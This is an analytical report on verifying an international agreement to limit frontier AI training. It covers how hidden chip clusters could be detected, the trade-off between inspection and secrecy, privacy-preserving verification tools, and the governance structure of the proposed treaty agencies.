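Builders, electricians, technicians and suppliers can expose a project of any size, but a small project involves fewer of them. If each person who knew about a project had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it that year would be 63 per cent with 200 people (1 − 0.995^200) and 10 per cent with 20.

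The true rate could be far lower. In the Soviet biological weapons programme, the first major defection came 14 years after the treaty banning such weapons took effect. If the programme averaged 20,000 employees, that is one major defection per 280,000 person-years. At that rate, a project of 200 people would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of exposure each year. The rate should be higher for AI researchers, who can travel more freely, but nobody knows by how much.

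*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that secret AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

### The drafters' ratings

An appendix to the November 2025 draft rates each method by the size of the cluster it is meant to find. The table gives the ratings for international verification, with a dash where the appendix has none.

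| Method | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports by owners | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Supply-chain records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
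| Black-market monitoring | – | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | – | – | – |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Payment for handing in chips | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
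| Tracking by chip firmware | – | – | – | Somewhat | Somewhat |

Scher and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement, not on trials, and "very useful" does not correspond to any particular chance of success. They rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors but only somewhat useful to a country's own authorities, because foreigners have few other ways to learn about a secret site, not because informants are more likely to approach them.

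The table also makes government-run projects look easier to find than they are. Owners' reports won't reveal a cluster that the state is hiding, and inspectors can't visit a site until they suspect it. A state-run site with 100 chips would therefore have to be found mainly through purchase records, smuggling investigations and informants. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about satellites at any scale and treat them as a supplement to their six main layers of verification.

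### What satellite surveys have found

The best published test of satellite detection supports the lower ratings below 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report on a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

Four sites are too few to show where detection fails, and an intelligence service with better images might do much better. The classifier also looked for data centres whose owners were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most unconcealed sites with at least about 10,000 H100s, but they cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

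In a broader survey, Epoch AI combined satellite images with permits and company documents to locate the buildings that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch chose to look only for large sites, so a full search would find more. It had traced more than three-quarters of the chips to an owner, which shows that it is much easier to learn who bought a chip than where it is.

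### Smuggled and missing chips

The chip tracking that Scher and Thiergart recommend works badly for chips that have already disappeared. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its median estimate of the smuggled chips' share of China's training capacity was 10 per cent, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

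The range is wide because the evidence is indirect. For instance, CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Server sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips, though they may have exaggerated.

If 140,000 H100s were in one place, they could exceed the computing limit in MIRI's proposed ban on training in about two hours, but they are probably scattered among many buyers. Many of those buyers have no reason to hide from the Chinese government, which could find and register their chips if it wanted to comply. An amnesty would help. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy chips from their owners or subsidise electricity for those who move them to monitored sites.

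In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 under a deal called Plan A. A reader commenting on *additional research for plan a* quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is in that range.

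The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a future world stock of more than 100 million. The same percentages of today's 20.2 million chips would be between 20,000 and 283,000. The estimate seems to cover only what China could divert by the start of the deal, since according to a reply it does not account for later detection. The group says it remains substantially uncertain and many of its members had different intuitions about secret projects.

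### Training spread over many sites

Newer methods of distributed training let separate groups of chips work independently and share their results only occasionally. This would let a secret project use many sites that were each too small to attract attention.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says that the November draft did not deal with this adequately. The draft already counted chips as one cluster if they worked together, but inspectors who found one small site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger network. MIRI has therefore added a memory limit. A set of chips now counts as a covered cluster if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if it is below the limit on computing power. Ten H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each, would exceed the memory limit.

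MIRI estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. It thinks such a network would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites, and that its operators would be highly unlikely to keep it secret.

This argument is convincing only for very large runs. Parshall calculates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 34,000 sites under the memory limit, but a 10^26 run would take only 298 and a 10^25 run only 15. MIRI's own ban starts at 10^24 FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that existing technical countermeasures are not enough, but that chip registries, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence could together make it possible to monitor distributed training again.

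### An estimate from the power grid

Parshall made the most detailed estimate of how many inspections would be needed by studying electricity use in the United States. A site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households. Most businesses use far less power at night than during the day. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had similarly steady demand.

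About 943,000 American commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average. If the same fraction of them had steady demand, the authorities would have about 7,000 to check, so a small site with its own meter would be fairly easy to find. This is more hopeful than the drafters' ratings, which give electricity monitoring no value below 10,000 chips, even for a country's own authorities.

Utilities already look for suspicious electricity use. Sacramento's utility searched for customers averaging more than 3.8 kilowatts and gave their names to police looking for cannabis growers. A civil liberties group sued over this. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, from some 4,000 sites at the peak. The utility cut the theft by more than 80 per cent by comparing readings from different parts of its network. But before that, the growers had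 been taking an average of 97 megawatts, enough to run about 60,000 H100s.

Sites that share a meter with a much larger user are harder to spot, so inspectors would have to visit some buildings at random. If k of N possible buildings contain hidden chips, the chance that n random visits reach at least one is roughly:

1 − (1 − k ÷ N)^n

In one of Parshall's cases, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses 131 of about 235,000 possible buildings. Inspectors would need about 5,300 visits over two years, or 2,650 a year, for a 95 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the 131. The table gives the number of visits needed per year under more pessimistic assumptions about where the chips could be.

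| Size of the hidden run | Visits a year for a 90% chance | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33,142 | 39,966 | 52,943 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5,350 | 6,748 | 9,780 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 621 | 804 | 1,220 |

The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a large government could manage most of these numbers. They are based on the assumption that inspectors always recognise hidden chips when they visit the right building. MIRI's ban would be much harder to enforce this way, because a run of 10^24 FLOP would need only one or two sites with 16 chips. A 95 per cent chance of finding them would take roughly 90,000 to 110,000 visits a year.

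The estimate also depends on honestly reported electricity data, so it applies to a company hiding from its government but not to a government that controls the meters. It excludes sites that generate their own power. Foreign inspectors could not compensate for these gaps with challenge inspections. At 20 visits a year, they would have about a 2 per cent chance of reaching one of the 131 sites in two years.

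### Finding a project in time

A secret AI project has to be found before it finishes, because nobody can recall a finished model once its makers have copied it. The IAEA similarly bases its deadlines for detecting missing nuclear material on how quickly a state could turn that material into a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within a month, since conversion could take only weeks, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work.

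The time available to detect a secret AI project depends on how many chips it uses. If p is the chance of detecting the project in any one month, the chance of detecting it within n months is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The monthly chances in the table are invented, and the times are based on the efficiency that the drafts assume.

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Monthly chance of detection | Found before the run ends | Found at least 30 days before |
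|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | 50% | 23% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 117 days | 10% | 33% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 2% | 54% | 53% |

The largest site is the easiest to detect in any one month but the most likely to finish undetected. The smallest runs ten times as long as the middle one, but its monthly chance of detection is only five times lower. This result would reverse if small sites were much harder to find. With a monthly chance of detection of 0.2 per cent, the 1,000-chip project would have a 7 per cent chance of being caught before it finished.

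The last column matters because governments need time to check the evidence, vote and act. A 10,000-chip run would take much less than the seven months the IAEA needed to request a special inspection in North Korea.

Monitoring construction would give intelligence services more time to find a secret project. If builders took a year to prepare the 10,000-chip site, and the chance of detection was 10 per cent a month throughout, the total chance would rise from 33 to 81 per cent. Monitoring construction matters even more at MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which the same site would reach in 28 hours. The chance of detection during the run itself would be 0.4 per cent. To stop such a breakout, intelligence services would have to find the site before anyone switched it on.

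A cheater can't stretch a run out indefinitely, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. Parshall uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the logarithmic yearly growth rates of chip performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. If a treaty held yearly growth to 6, 50 and 3 per cent respectively, T would be about two years. At recent rates it would be four and a half months. If the limits on chips and spending held but the research ban failed, and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, T would be about ten months. Secret projects would then have to use more chips for less time, leaving governments less time to respond.

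### The cost of false alarms

An agency can catch more projects by acting on weaker evidence, but it will also accuse more innocent owners. Suppose a country has 500 buildings large enough for 10,000 chips, and each innocent one has a 0.5 per cent chance of looking suspicious in a given month. The agency would get about 30 false alarms a year, more than its quota of 20 challenge inspections. During a secret run of 117 days, it would get nearly ten false alarms and have a one-in-three chance of a true one.

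If the verification body lowered its standard of evidence, doubling the monthly chance of detection to 20 per cent, it would catch 58 per cent of secret training runs before they finished. But if the false alarm rate rose to 2 per cent, it would have 120 false alarms a year. Governments would start to refuse visits and might dismiss a correct accusation.

### How much detection would deter cheating?

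The agency may not need to catch every project if the risk of being caught is enough to discourage governments from trying. Parshall uses a simple condition from the theory of inspections. A rational government cheats only if:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 50 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating if the penalty is as large as the gain, and a 10 per cent chance is enough if the penalty is nine times the gain. The 33 per cent chance in the 10,000-chip example would deter a government only if the penalty were more than twice the gain.

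The values in this formula are the potential cheater's own estimates. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone would see no gain in building it. One that expected it to bring permanent military superiority might not be deterred even by a 90 per cent chance of detection. The penalty also has to be credible, but under the November draft the United States or China could expect to veto any penalty against itself.

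Uncertainty can help the agency deter secret projects. A government does not know what its rivals' satellites and agents can see, or which of its own engineers might talk, so it may overestimate the risk of being caught. The inspections that Parshall describes could also deter companies, which governments can punish far more easily than they can punish each other.

### Would a hidden project have to keep up?

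Supporters of Plan A are optimistic partly because their plan lets supervised AI projects continue. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the supervised ones. The remaining 1 per cent would still be about 200,000 of today's chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in six days if they were all as fast as an H100.

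The argument is weaker for MIRI's halt. If nobody else is allowed to advance, a secret project only has to get past the point where everyone else stopped, which takes far fewer chips than keeping pace with advancing rivals. A halt therefore needs better detection than Plan A does, even though its rules are simpler.

The inspectors' task also gets easier over time in one respect. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain, if the agency tracks every new chip from the factory, it only has to search for chips that were already missing when the agreement began. Those chips will wear out, and their owners will struggle to replace them.

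Sceptics expect better methods to outweigh this advantage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps improving, the physical detectability of frontier training runs "could erode within a decade". Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips will become unworkable sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring declared ones will.

Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a secret project with tens of thousands of chips if they began looking before it was built, but little chance of finding one that used a few dozen chips to pass MIRI's threshold slowly. The number of chips needed for a dangerous model will also fall. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then in about two years 1,000 chips could do what 10,000 can do today, and in about four years 100 chips could. Satellites would then be of little use, so how long they remain useful depends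 largely on how well the research ban slows that improvement.

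## How can inspectors learn enough without learning secrets they should not have?

Almost every check on AI chips gives the inspecting side information that it could use for other purposes. An inspector who counts the servers in a data centre can also see where the power lines enter and who works there. Political scientists have studied this problem in past weapons treaties, and some think it explains why such treaties are so rare.

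### Why states refuse to be open

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that a state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the lack of arms control, by letting the rival look everywhere. States refuse because the rival would also learn how to win a war against them. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

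In their model, one state might secretly arm and another watches it. A deal saves both of them the cost of an arms race, and the watching state can offer part of that saving as a reward for compliance. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state has no reason to cheat if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves, and k is the cost of trying. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if caught and punished. The model assumes that everyone notices a successful effort at once, so the cheat loses the reward whether the effort succeeds or is caught first.

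If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, the monitors need at least a 44 per cent chance of detection. If G rises to 80, they need at least 67 per cent.

Access also has an upper limit, beyond which the watching state would learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and attack. Suppose satellites alone give a 20 per cent chance of detection, sensors at the site raise it to 50 per cent, and unrestricted inspections raise it to 90 per cent, but any access that gives more than 60 per cent would put the host in danger. If the monitors need 44 per cent, the sensors are enough, but if they need 67 per cent, no deal is possible because the access required would endanger the host.

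If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting the weapon. This seems encouraging for AI, but the result depends on the two sides being able to divide whatever they are competing for. A country that expected superintelligence to make it permanently dominant might want more in return for accepting limits than its rival could offer.

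### The historical evidence

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspections, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain refused to be inspected, partly because inspectors would have discovered how few military supplies it had. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

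The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem in the 1980s when they negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American officials first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most secret factories. The treaty of 1987 instead gave each side continuous access to one of the other's missile factories. The Americans knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations under these rules, but thought they would detect enough.

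In the 1990s, the security office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspectors could not investigate the office without learning how to reach him, and American spies had infiltrated the UN inspections. The weapons no longer existed, and Iraq obstructed visits mostly at sites connected with Saddam's safety, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was still hiding weapons.

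The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how important the cases are, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, and governments also had other reasons to keep arming, such as the hope of staying ahead. The missile treaty is the best evidence for their theory, because the two sides agreed to it after finding a less revealing way to inspect.

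Coe and Vaynman also mention a deal that nobody tried, in which the great powers would have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that spies could spot a violation without entering a factory. That would have cost far too much. MIRI's proposed halt follows a similar logic, since inspectors need to know much less about a data centre if its owner has switched it off.

### What is at stake in a data centre

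| Secret | Checks that could expose it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Rerunning declared work, testing models | A rival gets the model without training it |
| Training methods and data | Reading code, auditing laboratories | A cheat gets a better model from the same number of chips |
| Users' data | Recording network traffic | Loss of privacy and business secrets |
| Military and intelligence work | Recording traffic, visiting sites, interviewing staff | A rival learns about plans, targets and sources |
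| Computing capacity and weak points | The chip register, power readings, maps of connections | A rival learns what to sabotage or bomb |

The last row is hard to avoid, because the agency cannot verify a register without knowing where the chips are. The MIRI drafts also allow military strikes on AI hardware in some circumstances, so states may see the register as a list of targets. For the largest sites, the register adds little to what satellites already show, but the risk is greater for small or military sites whose locations are still secret.

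### Daley's three warnings

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this history to a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, warns that the evidence of compliance also contains secrets. A monitor checking the size of a training run might ask about chips, connections and network traffic. The answers would also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how a laboratory organises its work.

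Daley borrows a comparison from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). Missile silos are easy to distinguish from civilian buildings, but the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large data centre is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it can be used for many purposes.

How much secret information an inspection exposes depends on the rule being checked. Counting chips at a known commercial site reveals fairly little, but checking a research ban reveals far more, because an inspector has to read a laboratory's code to compare it with a list of approved methods. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, explains that nothing can remove the trade-off between verification and secrecy when the information needed for verification is the secret.

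Daley also warns that better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors. Analysts could work out when a laboratory runs its experiments from a series of harmless-looking compliance reports, especially if they combined the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and chip purchases. A rival could also store the data and study it again with better AI years later. Vaynman had already concluded that AI would make arms control agreements less likely overall, because a state cannot tell what a rival might infer using its software.

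The experiments with power sensors support this warning. If a sensor can distinguish training from inference, it can also show a competitor when a company starts training its next model.

Limiting the answers that leave a site would protect a model's weights much better than it would protect ideas. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits. A hostile device that hid secrets in 1,000 such answers a day would need about 22 million years to send out the weights. But it could send a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method, which is only 80,000 bits, in 80 days.

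Daley also warns that no measurement can settle how much verification is enough. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the nuclear test ban debate. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, though this would be hard to do in secret. Opponents of a ban took this possibility as proof that verification would fail, while supporters stressed the difficulty. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly cite any imaginable way to hide a training run. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) also advises verifiers to avoid worst-case thinking.

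In Daley's view, fear of spying and doubt about compliance make each other worse. A state that fears spying allows less access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Politicians in the rival state then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

Daley does not measure how strong this cycle is, and the missile treaty shows that states can escape it. But the Americans could tolerate a few hidden missiles because they had thousands of other nuclear weapons. An agreement to give warning of large training runs could tolerate small violations too. MIRI's halt has less room for error, since even 17 undeclared H100s would violate it.

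Daley wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that they separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what they collected, kept and disclosed. He says nobody knows whether this is possible against a hostile state. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is more hopeful that new tools can make rules credible without exposing secrets. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) expects the difficulties to be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame, but only if engineers first develop secure, affordable ways to inspect hardware that protect privacy.

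### Managed access

Managed access lets the host hide what inspectors do not need to see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to the presence or absence of listed substances. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms to enter rather than entering them all. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

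Some of these rules would work well in a data centre. A host could cover screens and labels while inspectors counted chips and followed cables. But logging off the computers would hide the activity that AI inspectors needed to check, so an AI treaty would need a different rule.

Limiting the number of rooms inspectors can enter also makes hidden servers harder to find. If inspectors can enter only 30 of 100 rooms, they have a 30 per cent chance of finding servers hidden in a single room. The host could improve their chances without revealing more by letting them look through every door before choosing 30 rooms to search closely.

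Human inspectors are also hard to control because, as Vaynman observes, a host can confiscate their notes but not their memories. With a camera, the host can limit what it records by fixing its resolution and direction in advance.

Governments have practised managed access in trial inspections at chemical and military sites. But nobody has ever requested a real challenge inspection, so the rules for managed access have not been tested against a government that had a violation to hide.

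### Equipment that both sides trust

Inspectors under the missile treaty used a measurement that revealed only what it had to. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk made a permitted missile that, inside its container, looked much like a banned one. American inspectors installed an X-ray machine at the factory gate that could distinguish the two without showing the details of the permitted missile. But the two governments argued over how to operate the machine, and in 1990 the Soviet Union moved several missiles out of the factory before the dispute was settled.

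Nuclear scientists have since built devices called information barriers. Britain and Norway developed one that measures radiation from a sealed container and shows only a green or red light. They tested it with radioactive samples, but no treaty has yet used such a device to check warheads.

An AI agency could use a similar device to show whether a cluster's power use matched its declared work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that would detect tampering and send out only their own measurements. Researchers have tested power sensors on single chips, but mainly to see whether the sensors can detect training rather than whether they can protect secrets from a hostile state.

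Each side would also fear that the other had tampered with the device. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from MIRI, Cankaya proposes that each side supply its own processors and that both sets do the same calculation, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. Simple optical parts that anyone can inspect would give the host a copy of every outgoing message, so the host would notice if the verifier's device sent anything extra.

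This would not hide the meaning of the agreed message itself. The simpler the measurement, the easier it is for the host to judge what the message reveals, so a basic power meter may be more acceptable than a better sensor with secret software.

### Analysis that never leaves the site

Some checks need much more detailed evidence than a power reading. Cankaya wants to record enough to identify every piece of work the chips do, because a total count of operations would not show whether someone had used an approved model for a forbidden purpose. This record would contain nearly every secret in the building, so it would stay there. The verifier would hold only fingerprints of the record, as with the device that Cankaya and colleagues designed for recording network traffic. To check a fingerprint, the host would load the matching records into guarded computers with no outside connection. The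 computers would repeat the work and give an answer in a form agreed beforehand, such as whether an approved model produced the output.

The verifier learns the answer without seeing the records. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

Accidental errors could undermine this arrangement. A cosmic ray can change a bit in a computer's memory, which makes an honest record look false. If the system checked 5 million pieces of work a day and one in a million failed by accident, there would be five disputes a day. To settle a dispute, the host might have to reveal more than it had agreed to. A dishonest verifier might cause errors deliberately to see more.

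Nobody has built the whole system. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes a Harvard prototype that handles the small random differences between repeated AI calculations. The prototype makes it easier to repeat the work, but it does not secure the computers against two hostile governments.

Some recent AI chips already offer confidential computing, which could let a company run an evaluator's secret test on its secret model without either side seeing the other's material. But *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current versions are generally impractical for large-scale training or for running the biggest models. Current versions also offer limited protection against someone who can open the machine, and they require trust in the chip's manufacturer. They are therefore better suited to an audit between two companies than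 to a treaty between the United States and China.

Even a secure computer's answers can reveal too much. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) therefore proposes letting users inspect each disclosure. An AI treaty could give the host the same right, but it would also need to set a deadline after which a withheld answer would count as a refusal. Otherwise, the host could suppress any answer that proved a violation.

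### Proving a claim without revealing the work

Cryptography might eventually make the guarded computers unnecessary. A developer would start with a commitment, a short code that fixes a set of records without revealing them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a common type called a Merkle tree. A program computes a fingerprint of each record, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one is left. The developer can later prove that a record was in the set by revealing it along with one fingerprint from each level, which comes to 20 fingerprints for a million records.

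With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a statement about its records is true without revealing any of them. For example, it could prove that a training run used less than 10^24 FLOP while keeping the model's design secret.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way for inspectors to check pre-training without learning the developer's secrets. The developer would commit to a description of the run before it starts and make further commitments as it proceeds. Proofs would then show that the actual calculations followed the description and kept to the rules. They estimate that a deployable first version would take about three years to develop and would slow training by less than 10 per cent. They also list thirteen unsolved problems.

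Researchers have already proved smaller AI calculations this way, but the proofs take far more computing than the calculations themselves. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured six proof systems and found that the step requiring the most computing varied with the system and the length of the input. A chip that speeds up one step may therefore reduce the total only slightly. The computing required has fallen quickly, and *AViD Workshop 2026* considers real-time proofs for the largest models increasingly plausible in the coming years, though only for inference.

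Like rerunning declared work, even a perfect proof would not show that the chips had done nothing else.

### Separate rules for military facilities

Governments will probably resist all these measures most strongly at military sites. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but no regular monitoring of military bases, including those where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this choice because the United States could have used information about the bases to attack them. They think a deal with perfect transparency might have been impossible.

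An AI treaty could not simply exempt military chips, because even a small share of the world's chips could quickly reach the computing threshold at which MIRI proposes a ban. One per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, or about 200,000, could reach it in under an hour and a half. Even 1,000 exempt H100s would take only 12 days.

Negotiators could instead apply Scher and Thiergart's bandwidth limits to groups of 16 military chips. Each group could run a large existing model, but would need two years to reach the level at which MIRI would ban training. Inspectors would check the cables and count the chips, without seeing any software or data. They could do this during scheduled visits, after the host had covered everything else.

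This would leave two gaps. A group of 16 could exceed the lower limit on post-training in ten weeks. Smaller groups would narrow this gap but could not run the largest models. Inspectors also could not tell whether a military laboratory was using its models for forbidden research unless the armed forces accepted checks on what they asked their models to do.

Keeping secret work in separate buildings would also help. A company that trains models for the public and analyses intelligence in the same data centre has a good reason to keep inspectors out. Moving the intelligence work elsewhere would let it open the larger site to them, though the move would show its rival which building to watch.

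### The agency as a target

An independent agency could in principle avoid the trade-off by inspecting everything and telling members only whether each state had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if states trust the agency to be impartial and to keep spies out. Several governments and hackers have tried to get information from the existing agencies.

In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. Their hired car, parked at the hotel next door, had equipment in the boot for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Britain and an alleged chemical attack in Syria. The Netherlands expelled the officers, and Russia denied that they had been attacking the OPCW.

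The IAEA has had similar trouble. In 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that American officials had listened to phone calls by the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei. In 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo broke into an old IAEA server and published contact details of more than 100 nuclear experts. In 2025 the IAEA said Iran had collected and analysed its confidential documents. A government that knows what inspectors suspect can prepare its answers and remove the evidence they would look for.

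The MIRI drafts let an AI agency request copies of models from monitored training runs. Thieves could use these copies sooner than the valuable secrets that other inspection agencies hold, because they could run a stolen model the same day but would still have to build a bomb after stealing a nuclear inspection report. The agency could avoid this danger by testing models on their owners' premises.

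### The cost of splitting or discarding data

Storing everything in one place makes analysis easier, but a single break-in could then expose every member's information. The table compares three arrangements, assuming each office has an independent 5 per cent chance of a break-in each year.

| Arrangement | Chance that thieves get something | Chance that they get everything |
|---|---|---|
| One central store | 5% | 5% |
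| Ten stores, each with a tenth of the data | 40% | Almost zero |
| One encrypted store, with a key that needs three of five offices | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Dividing the data among ten stores prevents a total loss but makes a small theft much more likely. Splitting the key works better in this example because thieves who break into one or two offices learn nothing. But the offices might all use the same software, so one flaw could let thieves into all five. Any three offices could also block access by refusing to cooperate, which would be dangerous if inspectors had only hours to act.

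Dividing the data among analysts can also prevent them from seeing a pattern. In the smelter example, two independent reports together gave a 67 per cent probability of a hidden cluster. An analyst who saw only one of them would estimate 9 or 17 per cent, and might not investigate. A small team with access to all the files could solve this, but its members would be obvious recruitment targets for a foreign intelligence service.

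Collecting or keeping less data also makes cheating harder to detect. An agency that kept only hourly averages of power use would reveal less about a company's work, but would lose the once-a-second rhythm that can expose training. An agency that deleted its records after 90 days could miss a slow training run on a few chips, and could not search old records when someone discovered a new way to cheat.

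A better compromise is to leave detailed records with the host and store only commitments to them at the agency. The agency could later check that the host had not changed the records. Each commitment should include a random number, because a thief who stole the commitments could otherwise guess simple records, such as the number of chips at a site, and test each guess against them.

The host could still destroy a record that proved its guilt. The agency would see that a record was missing but not what it had contained. The treaty could require the host to keep a second encrypted copy of each record in another building, and treat the loss of both copies as grounds for an immediate inspection.

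## Should the agency or the great powers be the main verifier?

MIRI's first draft makes the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) "the primary verifier of treaty compliance", while its November 2025 draft leaves much of the checking to American and Chinese officials and has the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) coordinate.

### How each agency would be governed

Both agencies would start with the same seven divisions, including ones for tracking chips, controlling research and consolidating intelligence. They differ mainly in who directs and funds them.

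| | ISIA (first draft) | CTB (November 2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of all members | Meets at least once a year, one vote each | None |
| Executive Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The US and China at first |
| Most council decisions | A majority agrees | Every council member agrees |
| Choosing or removing the agency's head | Two-thirds of the council agree | Every council member agrees |
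| Budget | All members pay, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members pay |
| Training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | 30 days of silence from the agency counts as approval | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Amending the treaty | No member votes against | Every council member agrees |

In the November draft, each council member can also veto the CTB's decisions. China could cancel an order to pause a Chinese training run, and the United States could cancel an order to switch off an American data centre. Either country could also keep a friendly director in office for a full four-year term, because removing one requires both countries' votes.

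The two agencies would fail in different ways. Under the November draft, if the United States and China quarrelled and recalled their inspectors, nobody in any member state could legally start a training run above 10^22 FLOP. An overwhelmed ISIA might let some runs through by not replying in time, although it can extend its deadline as often as it likes. MIRI would rather lose useful training than permit dangerous training, so the November rule suits it better.

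By contrast, a quarrel could loosen the thresholds. An emergency cut by the head of either agency would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A majority could keep the lower limit under the first draft, but under the November draft a single veto would restore the old one, however much algorithms had improved.

### Why did MIRI change the design?

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the first draft, already contains much of the argument for the second. Its notes warn that a central agency requires more trust, and that some states might doubt its independence from its most powerful members. They mention a narrow arrangement between the United States and China as an alternative that would require each side to give up less autonomy and secrecy. The draft nevertheless uses a central agency, to illustrate what states could build if leaders around the world recognised the danger.

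The November draft assumes much less trust. Scher and colleagues want power over the agreement to reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities". They argue that fewer decision-makers can change the rules faster, and that parallel verification would not hamper the intelligence work the United States and China already do. MIRI's summary of May 2026 says the plan centers on these two countries because they lead in AI, and accepts that the council may never add other members.

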